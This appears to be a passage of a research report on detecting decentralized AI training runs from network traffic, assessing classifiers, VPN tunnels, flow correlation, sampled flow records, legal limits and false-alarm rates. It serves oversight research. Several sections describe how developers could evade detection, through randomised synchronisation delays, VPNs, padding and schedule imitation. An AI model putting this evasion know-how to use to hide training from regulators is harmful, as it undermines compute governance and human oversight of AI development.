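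The repair could also create a false rhythm in traffic from devices that aren't doing federated learning. It assumes that every device is taking part, and when it finds a long gap between downloads, it inserts whole rounds of the usual length.

FLINT performed much worse in the open-world test than in the closed-world one. Shuvo and colleagues tested whether it could reject unfamiliar models and ordinary background traffic, which they grouped as "Others". FLINT rejected any window for which its confidence fell below a threshold, which they set so that it would accept about 90% of windows from familiar model families. At that threshold, it also accepted 88.9% of the "Others" windows.

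FLINT rejected about 10% of the traffic it should have accepted and 11% of the traffic it should have rejected, so its confidence was almost useless for telling whether traffic belonged to a known family. A classifier like this would usually mislabel a video call as training for a particular kind of neural network.

There are better ways to reject unknown traffic. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) used ordinary app traffic to compare a similar confidence threshold with a rule that rejects traffic far from every known class. When each rule was set to accept 95% of known traffic, the confidence threshold wrongly accepted 56% of unknown traffic and the distance rule 36%. Even the lower rate is far too high for searching a network where almost all the traffic is unknown.

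### Framework, testbed or training

*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a general problem with such classifiers. They can't read encrypted content, so they learn from whatever else differs between the classes, including shortcuts, which are accidental differences caused by how the data was recorded. A classifier that relies on shortcuts scores well on its own dataset and fails elsewhere.

The problem is common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) examined 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. In one of its examples, an attack detector trained on data with many attacks from the same region may learn to recognise that region's addresses instead of the attacks.

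Even without addresses, a classifier can score misleadingly well if flows from the same recording appear in both the training and test data. Sharma and colleagues tested a classifier that saw only the sizes, directions and timing of packets and a few totals per flow, using 75 recordings of one app each. Its average F1 score was 0.992 when they split the flows at random between training and test data, but 0.567 when they kept all the flows from each recording on the same side of the split.

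Some of that drop also happened because several apps appeared in only one or two recordings, so they were missing from either the training or the test data. But Sharma and colleagues showed directly that packet sizes and timing can reveal which recording a flow came from. Classifiers trained to identify the recording were right far more often than they would have been by always guessing the most common one.

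Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, found a similar effect with machines. On a widely used collection of VPN and ordinary traffic, one modern classifier scored 78.3% when the same machines could appear in the training and test data, but only 23.2% on traffic from machines absent from the training data. The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. On another collection, the classifier's score fell from 99.1% to 75.2%.

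Some shortcuts are easy to remove. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 50% when the researchers hid port numbers and packet counters during the test. It reached 91% after they retrained it without these fields, so it had relied on information it didn't need. A particular workstation's influence on the gaps between packets would be much harder to remove, because those gaps also contain the information the classifier is supposed to use.

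In the Milan study, the two kinds of traffic differed in nearly every way. The federated flows came from containers on one workstation, used one framework and apparently weren't encrypted. The other flows came from laptops on Wi-Fi, and most of what laptops send is encrypted. A classifier could get a high score by recognising any of these differences.

The classifier probably couldn't have learned to recognise training itself, because 20 packets contain too little information. In the middle of a large upload, every packet is full-sized and closely follows the last, so 20 packets of model weights look much like 20 packets of holiday photos unless the framework or the machine sends them in a characteristic way. The everyday traffic also doesn't seem to have included many large uploads, so the test hardly covered the most difficult comparison, which is between training and other large uploads.

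My best guess at a single explanation would be Flower's way of packaging and sending data, with some help from the testbed.

The classifier would then easily recognise 13-megabyte models sent by the same framework, Flower, as it did. It might not recognise participants in Covenant-72B, who uploaded files to Cloudflare with entirely different software. It might also flag unrelated programs, because many cloud services use gRPC, one of the protocols Flower relies on.

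FLARE and FLINT are more likely to have learned something about training, because a five-minute window contains several rounds. FLINT also tested compressing updates and padding them to a fixed size. Its classifier still identified about 80% of the samples correctly, so it didn't rely on size alone. With 5-megabyte updates, however, it recognised every RNN but no CNNs.

Both systems' testbeds used a few devices in one place. FLINT's evaluation also treated every window as independent. Shuvo and colleagues don't mention keeping windows from the same training session together, so FLINT may have been trained on other parts of the sessions it was tested on. Because the closed-world tests compared one kind of training with another, neither system needed to learn what training traffic has in common.

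### A fair test on language-model runs

A test for decentralized training would need recordings of language-model runs with different software, locations and networks. The recordings should include replicas that exchange files through shared storage, replicas that connect directly, and pipelines like Pluralis-8B. Each run would have to be entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and at least one test should use software that is absent from the training data.

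Sharma and colleagues propose a quick way to check the split between training and test data. Before training the real classifier, researchers train a very simple one on a single identifier, such as the server address or the name of the recording. If it does better than guessing, the split leaks information. In their app data, a classifier using only the server address scored 0.999 with a random split. The right split depends on the data. On a month of traffic from a national research network, keeping days or clients separate made no difference, but keeping servers separate lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.59.

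The ordinary traffic matters as much as the training traffic. It should span several days and include backups, copying between storage sites, video uploads, file sharing and scientific simulations. Some of it should come from the same machines as the training traffic, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising the hardware or the network.

Researchers would also have to count runs and hosts instead of windows. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 95% of runs, they would need to test it on about 59 independent runs without a miss. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one host in 10,000, they would need to test it on about 30,000 ordinary hosts without a false alarm. Language-model training runs over the internet are still too rare and expensive for the 59-run test.

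Simulated runs could cheaply make up for the shortage of real ones, because the traffic pattern depends on the size and timing of messages, not their content. A program that waits 20 minutes, uploads 2 gigabytes of random numbers and downloads 16 files of the same size would produce traffic much like a Covenant-72B participant's, without needing a GPU. Researchers could train a detector on simulated traffic and save the few real runs for the final test.

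The same program also shows the limit of any such detector. If the detector flags the imitation, it has recognised a schedule rather than training, and more data would not fix that.

A detector that passed the test on one network might still fail on another. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on each of their two datasets and tested it on the other, using three types of traffic found in both. It did no better than a trivial guess. Five labelled flows of each type from the new network raised its score from 0.25 to 0.68 in one direction, but only from 0.29 to 0.42 in the other. They ran this experiment only once, so the figures are uncertain. An internet provider could produce local examples by running imitation training on its own network.

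The test should also include developers who try to avoid detection. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a developer could disguise the pattern by postponing a synchronisation by several training steps. INTELLECT-1 took about 23 seconds per step, so a random delay of up to five steps would move each exchange by up to about two minutes. A detector that requires an exact period might miss such a run. Allowing two minutes of variation in a 46-minute cycle would probably still catch it, but would also match more backups.

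## What encrypted tunnels hide and what they leave visible

A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destination addresses that random delays leave readable, but it mostly preserves the timing patterns that those delays blur. VPN software on the customer's machine encrypts each packet, including its destination address, and sends it inside a new packet to the VPN company's server. The server removes the outer packet and forwards the original with the server's own address as the source. Replies return the same way.

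Many people and companies use VPNs for reasons unrelated to AI, so an observer would encounter encrypted tunnels even if no developer were trying to hide. Ordinary VPNs forward packets as soon as they arrive and don't add dummy data, because delays would slow the service and dummy data would use extra bandwidth. The customer's internet provider can't see the traffic's final destination, but it can still measure how much data passes, when, and in which direction.

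### What happens to each feature

Encrypted tunnels make packets slightly larger. WireGuard, a popular VPN protocol, adds 60 bytes to each packet on an IPv4 network, which leaves slightly less room for data. A 2-gigabyte upload in Covenant-72B would grow by about 4%. The growth is the same in every round, so the uploads would still match each other in size. An observer could still use that match to rule out incremental backups.

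A VPN barely changes the timing of traffic from a run that synchronises rarely. The detour through the VPN server adds between a few milliseconds and a few tenths of a second, which is negligible compared with a 21-minute period. The added delay matters more in a pipeline, and a distant VPN server could have pushed a Pluralis-8B contributor over that run's delay limit.

A VPN merges separate connections into one, so a Covenant-72B participant's upload and its 16 or so downloads would become a single exchange with the VPN server. The observer could still see each packet's direction, calculate the ratio of downloads to uploads, and estimate the number of contributors from it. The merger would hide more in Pluralis-8B. The averaging burst would still show up in per-minute totals, but the observer could no longer follow one trainer's exchange with the contributor or see that the same few machines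 receive every burst.

Merging also makes it more important how often the provider's router closes its flow records. A tunnel can stay open for days, and a single record for the whole period would hide the timing of the bursts. If the router closes its records every minute, the bursts remain easy to see. With 30-minute records, some would contain one Covenant-72B burst and others two, which is a much less obvious pattern.

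| Seen by the provider of a Covenant-72B participant | Without a tunnel | Through a VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Address at the far end | Cloudflare | VPN server |
| Transfers per round | about 17 | one combined exchange |
| Upload per round | 2 GB | about 4% more |
| Download per byte uploaded | about 16 | about 16 |
| Time between bursts | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |

Hiding the destination matters little here, because Cloudflare's address revealed almost nothing anyway. It matters much more when participants connect to each other directly. An observer could use their addresses to group the machines of one run, as LLMPrism does inside a data centre, but a VPN replaces all of them with the address of a server that thousands of unrelated users may share.

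Customers may also send their browsing and video calls through the same tunnel. This could hide a weak pattern on a home connection, but a rented server with eight GPUs carries little other traffic. Even a film streamed at 25 megabits per second would hardly disturb bursts of nearly a gigabit.

### Recognising applications inside a tunnel

*Matched-View Cross-Domain Evaluation of WireGuard VPN Traffic Classification Using Early-Flow Fingerprints* (Razooqi and Pekar, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what a tunnel preserves. Razooqi and Pekar recorded about 80 hours of traffic from ten devices in a home, capturing it both just before and just after WireGuard encrypted it. Software that could read the unencrypted traffic sorted 226,281 flows into 14 categories, including web browsing, email, downloads and calls. The researchers then trained classifiers on only the unencrypted recording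 and tested them on the encrypted one. The classifiers would have failed if the tunnel had scrambled sizes and timing.

The best classifier was a neural network that used the size, direction and timing of each flow's first 50 packets. On average, it recognised 97.5% of the flows in a category. Two classifiers built from decision trees reached only 60% and 75% with the same packets, but 84% and 93% with totals and averages for the whole flow. Razooqi and Pekar suspect that the trees learned exact thresholds for each packet position, which no longer fitted once the tunnel had changed the packet sizes, but they didn't test this.

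Their results also show that overall accuracy can mislead when some categories are rare. One of the tree-based classifiers labelled 96.8% of all flows correctly, the same as the neural network, yet it found only 1.4% of the flows in a category called "System". Two common categories made up 86% of the data, so missing the rest of the System flows barely lowered its overall accuracy. The neural network found 99% of email flows, but only 45% of the flows it labelled as email were email. Training traffic would be far rarer than either System or email traffic on an ordinary network.

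The training and test data contained the same flows, so the 97.5% figure measures the effect of the tunnel, not the ability to recognise new traffic. Razooqi and Pekar chose this design to isolate that effect. They also used the unencrypted recording to separate the packets into flows, which an outside observer couldn't do.

Basaldella, Mascarenhas and Moraes came closer to an outside observer's position in *Uma Ferramenta para Classificação de Tráfego Cifrado em VPNs*, a paper for a 2026 Brazilian security conference. A script on one virtual machine visited four websites and four video services through an OpenVPN tunnel, while a second virtual machine at the other end recorded only the encrypted packets. The researchers collected 800 sessions of about five minutes each and cut them into ten-second windows, without splitting any session's windows between the training and test data.

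The best classifier distinguished web browsing from video with an F1 score of 0.988 and identified which of the eight services was in use with a score of 0.972. Averaging its predictions over a whole session raised these scores to 1.00 and 0.988. Of the 20 features it used most often, 15 described the gaps between packets. Flow records don't contain these gaps, so a provider without packet-level recordings might do considerably worse.

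The conditions were favourable in other ways too. The script used one service at a time over a stable connection, nobody else shared the tunnel, and every service in the test data also appeared in the training data. Splitting the windows at random instead of by session changed the scores by less than 0.002, which suggests that having windows from the same session in both training and test data made little difference. But all the sessions came from the same pair of machines, so the comparison couldn't show whether the classifier had adapted to those machines.

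Neither experiment included model training. Together they make it very likely that a tunnel preserves enough information to distinguish activities as different as browsing and video. Distinguishing training from a backup of similar size is harder, and a ten-second window wouldn't help much. A Covenant-72B upload takes about 18 seconds, so a window could fall entirely inside one transfer and miss the rhythm of repeated transfers.

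### Why many published scores are too high

Studies that classify encrypted traffic often report high scores, but researchers rechecking these scores since 2025 have found that many depended on flawed data or tests.

One problem is the age of the data. In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) examined the public datasets that most studies rely on. They counted 98.9% of sessions as unencrypted in ISCXVPN2016, the standard dataset for VPN traffic, and 89.3% in a similar dataset of Tor traffic. In October 2024, by contrast, more than 93% of pages opened in Chrome were encrypted. The unencrypted shares may be somewhat too high, because the researchers looked for a few specific protocols and would have counted a VPN tunnel that used none of them as unencrypted. Even so, a classifier that reads raw bytes could have learned much of its skill from content that is no longer readable.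 Classifiers that use only sizes and timing avoid this problem, but they still learn from the applications of 2016.

Razooqi and Pekar point out another flaw in this collection. Its makers recorded VPN and ordinary traffic in separate sessions, so any difference between the two may come from what people were doing at the time. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* adds that identifiers found in only one application's recordings can reveal which application produced the traffic.

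A more serious problem is leakage between training and test data. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) retested classifiers that label single packets. Earlier studies had split the packets at random, so packets from one connection ended up in both the training and test data. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes of each connection from a random starting point. Packets from the same connection therefore carry similar numbers, and a classifier can use them to match a test packet to a labelled connection in the training data.

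The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers with the random split and with each connection kept on one side.

| Classifier | 16 applications, random | 16 applications, by connection | 120 websites, random | 120 websites, by connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 96.8% | 82.8% | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.5% | 79.1% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 98.4% | 80.4% | 97.4% | 40.7% |

The 16 applications come from the VPN collection, where the drop is moderate. For the websites, most of the apparent skill disappears.

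Zhao and colleagues confirmed the cause by randomising the TCP numbers and timestamps. When they did this only in the test data, ET-BERT's accuracy on websites fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they removed the numbers from the training data as well, it reached 52.2%. The second figure is fairer because retraining let the classifier adapt to the missing numbers. In a similar test by Yu and colleagues, erasing addresses lowered two classifiers' scores by 11 to 13 points, but retraining restored nearly all of the loss.

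Yu and colleagues also measured how much scores are inflated by testing on machines already seen in training, by varying the share of source addresses that appeared in both datasets. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points. After they masked addresses, ports and similar identifiers, the gain was still about 8 points, presumably because machines leave other traces in their traffic. A tunnel would also hide many identifiers from an observer, but not the timing of a machine's traffic.

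Removing shortcuts, features that help a classifier only on its training data, can make it more reliable on new networks. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) finds these features by comparing a classifier's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on data from a different setting. Removing them improved performance in new settings by up to three times, so at least one of the original classifiers must have scored no more than a third of the maximum outside its own dataset.

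Basaldella and colleagues avoided the leak within connections, but they tested on a single network with one user in the tunnel. Their scores are therefore best read as an upper limit on what an observer in the field could achieve.

### Detecting the tunnel itself

Recognising that someone is using a VPN is much easier than recognising what they use it for, because VPN protocols start connections in characteristic ways. *Using nDPI to solve real life problems* (Nardi, 2025) describes nDPI, a program that network operators use to identify traffic. nDPI usually needs only one or two packets to identify protocols based on UDP, including WireGuard, and four to ten for those based on TCP. Nardi doesn't count VPNs as a disguise, since they hide the content of traffic but not the fact that a VPN is in use.

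Most VPN apps can disguise the tunnel. nDPI can also flag some of these disguises, including an altered form of OpenVPN, encrypted web connections nested inside each other, and streams that look random from the start. It can't identify the original traffic, but Nardi considers a disguise suspicious in itself. The presentation gives no detection rates.

Zhao and colleagues measured how well classifiers separate VPN packets from others. Five published classifiers were right 75% to 91% of the time, and the researchers' own classifier, which concentrates on packet headers, was right 99.9% of the time. But this test used the collection with separate recording sessions, so some of that accuracy may come from differences between the sessions rather than from the VPN.

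Results from a working network would be more convincing. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, cite a test of a detector for anonymity-tool traffic at a university's internet connection. Its precision stayed above 93% even when ordinary traffic was 1,000 times as common as anonymity-tool traffic. That implies at most one false alarm for about every 13,000 ordinary samples, a far lower rate than any of the federated learning classifiers achieved.

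A list of VPN users is of little use unless it is combined with other features, because nearly all of them are doing something other than training AI. Very few VPN customers, for example, download more than 30 gigabytes through the tunnel every 21 minutes, and a provider could find them without knowing anything about the content.

### Matching the two ends

An observer who sees the traffic on both sides of a VPN server can recover the destination through flow correlation. Whatever enters the server has to leave it again, in nearly the same amount and almost immediately. The observer counts the bytes that enter from a customer in each second, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the bytes that leave towards each possible destination, y₁, y₂ and so on, shifted by the server's delay. The similarity of the two series is

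r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value near 1 means that the two flows rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

Most research on this method concerns Tor, a network that passes each connection through three relays so that none of them knows both ends. Tor doesn't hold packets back for long, because people use it for browsing. *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018) used a neural network to match the flows entering Tor with those leaving it. With about 900 packets from each flow, or roughly 900 kilobytes, it was 96% accurate, compared with 4% for an earlier method in the same setting. A single Covenant-72B upload contains more than 2,000 times as much data.

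The hard part of correlating traffic is recording both sides of the tunnel. On Tor, an observer has to watch a connection's first and last relays, which are usually in different networks and often in different countries. An ordinary VPN has one server, so the company that hosts it, or that company's network supplier, may see both sides. The VPN company can look up the connection directly while it is active. A customer's internet provider sees only one side, so it can't correlate the traffic without help from someone who sees the other.

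Busy servers also produce false matches. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 outgoing flows, there are a million possible pairs, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 wrong matches. Checking for matches over repeated rounds of a long training run removes most of these errors. If an unrelated flow has a 1% chance of matching in one round, its chance of matching in all three of three independent rounds is one in a million. The flows most likely to keep matching by mistake belong to other participants in the same run who use the same server, and an investigator would want to find those participants anyway.

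A provider with several Covenant-72B participants among its customers could still link them to one another by the shared rhythm of their traffic, even if each used a different VPN company. The provider would not need to see the far side of any VPN server, but it could not link the customers to a destination this way.

### A theorem about leakage

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, encrypted traffic must reveal something about the activity that produced it. They measure this leakage as mutual information, I, in bits. For an observer deciding between two equally likely activities, I ranges from zero bits, when the traffic is no help, to one bit, when it always identifies the activity.

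The theorem has five conditions:

- Before encryption, some measurable property of the traffic, such as the number of bytes per hour, differs on average by at least Δ between the two activities.
- Encryption and transmission change the traffic by at most C on average, on a scale that combines the sizes, times and directions of packets.
- The property changes by at most L for each unit of change in the traffic.
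- The observer's records preserve at least a fraction ρ of any difference, with ρ above zero.
- The distortion is small compared with the original difference: C < Δ / (2L).

The proof follows the difference on its way to the observer. Distortion can shift the average for each activity by at most LC, so at worst the two averages move 2LC closer together. A difference of at least Δ − 2LC remains, and the observer's records preserve a fraction ρ of that. A standard inequality converts the result into bits. For two equally likely activities, and with the observer's measurement scaled to lie between −1 and 1,

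I ≥ 1 / (2 ln 2) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

In an example from the paper, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and LC is 0.2. The formula then gives a minimum of only 0.04 bits, but the best possible classifier would still be right at least 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 independent observations, its error would fall below 3%.

Treating rounds as independent is a strong assumption when traffic repeats. One hundred rounds of Covenant-72B take about 35 hours, but a backup that happens to run on the same schedule will match the timing of every round. Watching for longer averages out random variation but doesn't help distinguish such a backup from training.

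The conditions also make "inevitability" a weaker claim than it sounds. The theorem assumes that the two activities differ and that the distortion is too small to hide the difference. Liu and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that real systems must be fast and have low overhead, which is reasonable for an ordinary VPN. But if someone accepts enough extra overhead, the second assumption fails and the theorem no longer guarantees that information leaks, although it still may. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training differs enough from backups, which requires measuring Δ for real traffic of both kinds.

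*Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) extends the theorem to many activities and to deliberate defences. The paper tests this extension on 19,000 recorded visits to 95 websites. Without a defence, three simple features (the share of incoming packets, the average gap between packets and how often the direction changed) revealed 1.14 of a possible 6.6 bits about which site a person had visited. Three defences that add dummy packets or split the traffic over several paths reduced this to between 0.45 and 0.59 bits.

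The guaranteed minimum was far lower, at 0.004 bits for the defence called FRONT, 0.00003 for WTF-PAD and zero for TrafficSliver. The theorem therefore helps little in predicting how much will leak in practice. Its calculations for individual websites are more informative. One site had such unusual traffic that an observer could tell it from the rest with an estimated accuracy of at least 64% even under FRONT, compared with 50% for guessing. A training run with large, regular bursts might stand out in the same way, but nobody has made this calculation for one.

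### The price of padding and delay

Padding adds dummy data to the traffic, and delay spreads the real data over more time. Both make different activities look more alike. Their costs are best known from research on website fingerprinting, in which an observer tries to work out which pages someone visits through an encrypted connection. Liu and colleagues collect these figures from earlier studies:

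| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tamaraw | 135% | 78% |
| BuFLO and CS-BuFLO | over 100% | not given |
| Walkie-Talkie | about 31% | about 34% |
| STAP | 18% | not given |

Tamaraw and BuFLO send data at fixed rates, whatever the person is doing, and greatly reduce an observer's accuracy. STAP adds much less overhead and reduces accuracy to 48%, which is still far better than guessing among dozens of sites. WTF-PAD and FRONT also add less overhead than the fixed-rate defences, but recent classifiers identify more than 90% of pages despite them. This suggests that the three simple features in the test with 95 websites captured only a small part of the information that WTF-PAD and FRONT leave visible.

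The percentages don't carry over directly to training. A web page loads within seconds and leaves few gaps to fill, whereas a Covenant-72B participant's connection was idle about 95% of the time. Filling those gaps with dummy traffic at the burst rate would multiply the total volume about 18 times. Delaying traffic would also slow training, much more in a pipeline than in a run that synchronises rarely.

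Padding can also attract attention, because a tunnel that carries a constant, heavy load for weeks is as unusual as the steady stream a developer could produce with Streaming DiLoCo.

### Which claims survive

An ordinary VPN hides only part of the evidence that certain hosts exchange data in a regular pattern. An access provider can still show that a customer sends and receives large amounts of data on a fixed schedule, but it can't show who is at the other end without records from the far side of the VPN server.

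A tunnel makes it harder to show that the pattern is model training, and how much harder depends on the run. For Covenant-72B, it would hide only Cloudflare's address, leaving the constant uploads, the 16-to-one ratio and the 21-minute period visible. For a run whose machines connect directly, it would hide which machines are connected to each other, which may be the best evidence that they belong to the same run. In both cases the customer's own address stays visible. If that address belongs to a company that rents out AI chips, it may be stronger evidence of training than the output of any classifier tested on tunnels so far.

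An observer who sees only tunnelled traffic can't show that a training run exceeds a legal compute threshold. If the run synchronises only rarely, its traffic gives no useful estimate of compute even without a tunnel. Pipeline traffic allows a rough token count, but the best way to get one is to count individual messages, which a tunnel blends together. The observer can still measure the total volume of traffic, but can't convert it into tokens without knowing the data format.

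## Searching a national network for unknown training runs

A VPN doesn't hide the repeating traffic pattern of a training run on the customer's own line, so an internet provider could look for the pattern there. A national search, however, starts without a suspect, so it has to cover tens of millions of lines (the connections of homes, offices and hosting companies) using the records that providers can afford to keep.

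### What sampled records keep

Large routers forward too many packets to record them all, so most sample one packet in every N and build their flow records from the sample. N is typically between 100 and 5,000, and routers report once a minute by default, according to *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of how flow records can expose hidden websites.

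Sampling is hard on small flows. *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007) found that more than 90% of the flows in a sampled recording consisted of a single packet, and *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) warns that short flows often disappear altogether. Large transfers survive much better, because the chance of picking a packet from a flow is proportional to the flow's length, as *On the Statistical Characterization of Flows in Internet Traffic* (2009) explains. For a transfer of n packets and random sampling of one in N,

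chance of appearing at all = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

expected number of sampled packets = n / N

typical error in the estimated volume = √(N / n)

The table applies these formulas to transfers from earlier sections, at 1,500 bytes per packet.

| Transfer | Packets | Sampled at 1 in 1,000 | Error | Sampled at 1 in 5,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, downloads in one round | 21 million | 21,000 | 0.7% | 4,100 | 1.6% |
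| Covenant-72B, one upload | 1.3 million | 1,300 | 3% | 270 | 6% |
| Streaming DiLoCo example, one fragment | 330,000 | 330 | 5% | 67 | 12% |
| Pluralis-8B, one averaging burst | 121,000 | 121 | 9% | 24 | 20% |
| Pluralis-8B, one message | 575 | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | – |

Packet sampling measures gigabyte-sized bursts with an error of only 3%. That is accurate enough to show that a participant's uploads hardly vary, and combining a day of rounds removes much of the error. The averaging bursts in Pluralis-8B would also stand out. If the router sampled one packet in 1,000, it would record about 90 packets of a contributor's uploads in an ordinary minute and about 210 in a minute with a burst.

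Packet sampling misses most individual pipeline messages. A message of 575 packets has a 44% chance of appearing in the records at all when one packet in 1,000 is sampled, and an 11% chance when one in 5,000 is. The sampled records therefore don't preserve the order of the messages.

One-minute totals also hide short cycles. An observer needs at least two records per cycle to detect it, so traffic that repeats faster than every two minutes looks like a steady flow. Rounds of 21 or 46 minutes are far longer than that, but Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges a fragment at every step, usually less than two minutes apart.

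Lee and colleagues show that a slow rhythm in traffic can still be recognized after heavy sampling. They set up a hidden website in the Tor network and downloaded a large file from it in alternate minutes for an hour at a time. They compared this on-off pattern with one-minute counts, sampled at one in 1,000, from 12,041 candidates, nearly all of them recordings of real Tor users. The best match was the right one in all 97 tests.

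A search for training would be harder in two ways. Lee and colleagues created the pattern themselves, so they knew exactly when each burst began, but an investigator would know neither the period nor the starting time. The margin between correct and wrong matches was also narrow, with the weakest correct match scoring 0.72 and the strongest wrong one 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Among 100 million lines instead of 12,000, some wrong candidates would probably score higher.

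Equipment and storage are lesser problems. In a test with real backbone traffic, a 2017 router that cost about $40,000 counted packets for 100,000 addresses without dropping any, and its totals were off by at most 0.05%. Lee and colleagues estimate that one-minute counts for 30,000 addresses take up about 516 megabytes a day. At the same rate, 100 million lines would need 1.7 terabytes a day, which a large provider could easily store, though counts per pair of addresses would take more space.

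### One network's view of the country

Lee and colleagues also simulated internet routes and found that, on average, one of the 14 largest backbone companies would see traffic in at least one direction for 95% of hidden websites. That figure overstates how much training such a company would see, because a hidden website can connect to any of Tor's many entry relays, which gives the company many chances to see it, while a participant in Covenant-72B exchanged files with a single storage service. An observer who sees only one direction also can't compare downloads with uploads.

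A test in Europe had less favourable results. Saidi, Mandalari and colleagues (2020), in *A Haystack Full of Needles*, sent traffic from 96 smart-home devices through a line at a provider with 15 million customers. The provider's routers recorded much of it, but a major European exchange point recorded none, because the provider wasn't a member and had private links to the big cloud and content companies. Traffic to a service like Cloudflare often takes such a private link, so only the access provider and Cloudflare are sure to see it.

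Even the access provider's records can have gaps, because many operators collect flow records only where their network connects to others. Two participants in the same network could then exchange updates without leaving a record.

### Legal limits

Laws restrict these searches because they begin with everyone's data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that member states may not require providers to retain all customers' traffic data to fight crime. It allowed an exception for serious and genuine threats to national security, for a limited time and under independent review. In the United States, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 bans bulk collection under several surveillance powers and requires each request to name a specific term, such as a person, an account or an address. American providers may examine traffic to run and protect their own networks,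 but the Stored Communications Act generally bars them from volunteering customer records to the government. An unreported training run would probably not meet any of these exceptions, so a standing national search would probably need new legislation in both the EU and the United States. *Beyond Training* notes that compute governance in general faces significant domestic privacy hurdles even where it is technically feasible.

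### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a country has 100 million lines, and 1,000 of them belong to sites that take part in training. A detector examines every line once. It flags 97.7% of the training sites and 0.11% of the other lines, the rates that the best Milan classifier achieved on federated learning. Then

true alarms = 1,000 × 0.977 = 977

false alarms = 99,999,000 × 0.0011 ≈ 110,000

precision = 977 / (977 + 110,000) ≈ 0.9%

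More than 99 percent of the alarms would be false. At one hour per alarm, checking them all would take one person about 60 years of working time.

A higher detection rate would hardly help, since even a perfect one would add only 23 true alarms. The false-positive rate decides the outcome:

| False-positive rate per line | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 110,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9% |
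| 0.001% | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 91% |

For an alarm to be right half the time, the detector may flag only about one ordinary line in 100,000.

The Tor Project raised the same objection in 2014 to an experiment that had traced Tor users through flow records. The experiment had produced 6 false matches in 90 trials with around 900 candidates each, and the project argued that such a method would not scale to networks with millions of candidates.

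In practice, the Milan classifier would do far worse than 0.9%, because its false-positive rate is per 20-packet window rather than per line. Half of all lines would have at least one false alarm after 630 windows, or about 19 megabytes of traffic. A rule that flagged a line after a single suspicious window would flag nearly every line in the country within a day. The classifier also relies on the gaps between consecutive packets. If only one packet in 1,000 were sampled, a window of 20 sampled packets would span about 20,000 real ones, and the gaps would no longer be between consecutive packets.

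Filtering lines by traffic volume first would make the task more manageable. Participants in Covenant-72B downloaded about 2.1 terabytes a day, and an established Pluralis-8B contributor uploaded about 190 gigabytes, both far more than nearly any household. Suppose only one line in 1,000 carries that much traffic. The detector then has to examine 100,000 lines, and a false-positive rate of 1%, rather than 0.001%, is enough for even odds that a flagged line is training. Even 1% may be hard to achieve, because these lines would belong largely to companies that move large amounts of data on a schedule. A detector that rarely mistakes web browsing for training might still make that mistake with many of these companies' lines.

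### What repetition can fix

Training runs last for weeks, so a provider can repeat the test on later days. If a detector's errors on different days were independent, requiring an alarm on two days in a row would reduce the false alarms from 110,000 to about 120. The detector would still catch 955 of the 1,000 sites, and precision would rise to 89%. Requiring a third day would remove nearly all the remaining false alarms.

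Systematic errors, unlike chance ones, don't go away over time. If a tenth of the false alarms come from routine activity, such as copying a database every 20 minutes, 11,000 of them will return every day, and precision will stay near 8% however long the provider waits.

The same distinction matters for methods that look for periodic traffic. The Lomb-Scargle periodogram, a common one, fits waves of many frequencies to a line's traffic and measures how strongly each is present. If the traffic is pure noise, the chance that the power at a given frequency exceeds z, in units of the noise, is about e⁻ᶻ. Checking 1,000 frequencies on each of 100 million lines makes 10¹¹ tests, so a threshold of z = 25 would let through only about one false alarm from noise nationwide. A real rhythm gains power with every additional record and would eventually pass that threshold, whether it comes from training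 or from a backup on a fixed schedule. With enough records, a provider can find all the periodic lines in a country almost without error, but it would still have to find out what they are doing.

### Traffic that looks alike

The table lists common sources of large, regular traffic, with a feature that might separate each from training.

| Traffic | What resembles training | What might separate it |
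|---|---|---|
| Incremental backups | large uploads on a schedule | size varies with the day's changes, little comes back |
| Full disk images | uploads of constant size | almost no download, usually once a day or less |
| Security cameras and live video | steady upload for weeks | no download of similar size |
| File synchronisation in a company | one upload, then many downloads of the same file | file sizes vary, activity follows working hours |
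| Scientific data transfers | terabytes between a few sites | addresses of known institutes, campaigns with a beginning and an end |
| Database copies between data centres | two-way traffic between fixed partners, day and night | volume follows customer demand |
| Blockchain nodes | constant contact with many partners, bursts at the same moment everywhere | bursts of a few megabytes instead of gigabytes |

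These distinctions follow from how the applications work, and each has exceptions. For example, a weather service may send files of constant size to a dozen partners every hour, all year. A company may keep disk images of equal size in several places and check them against one another.

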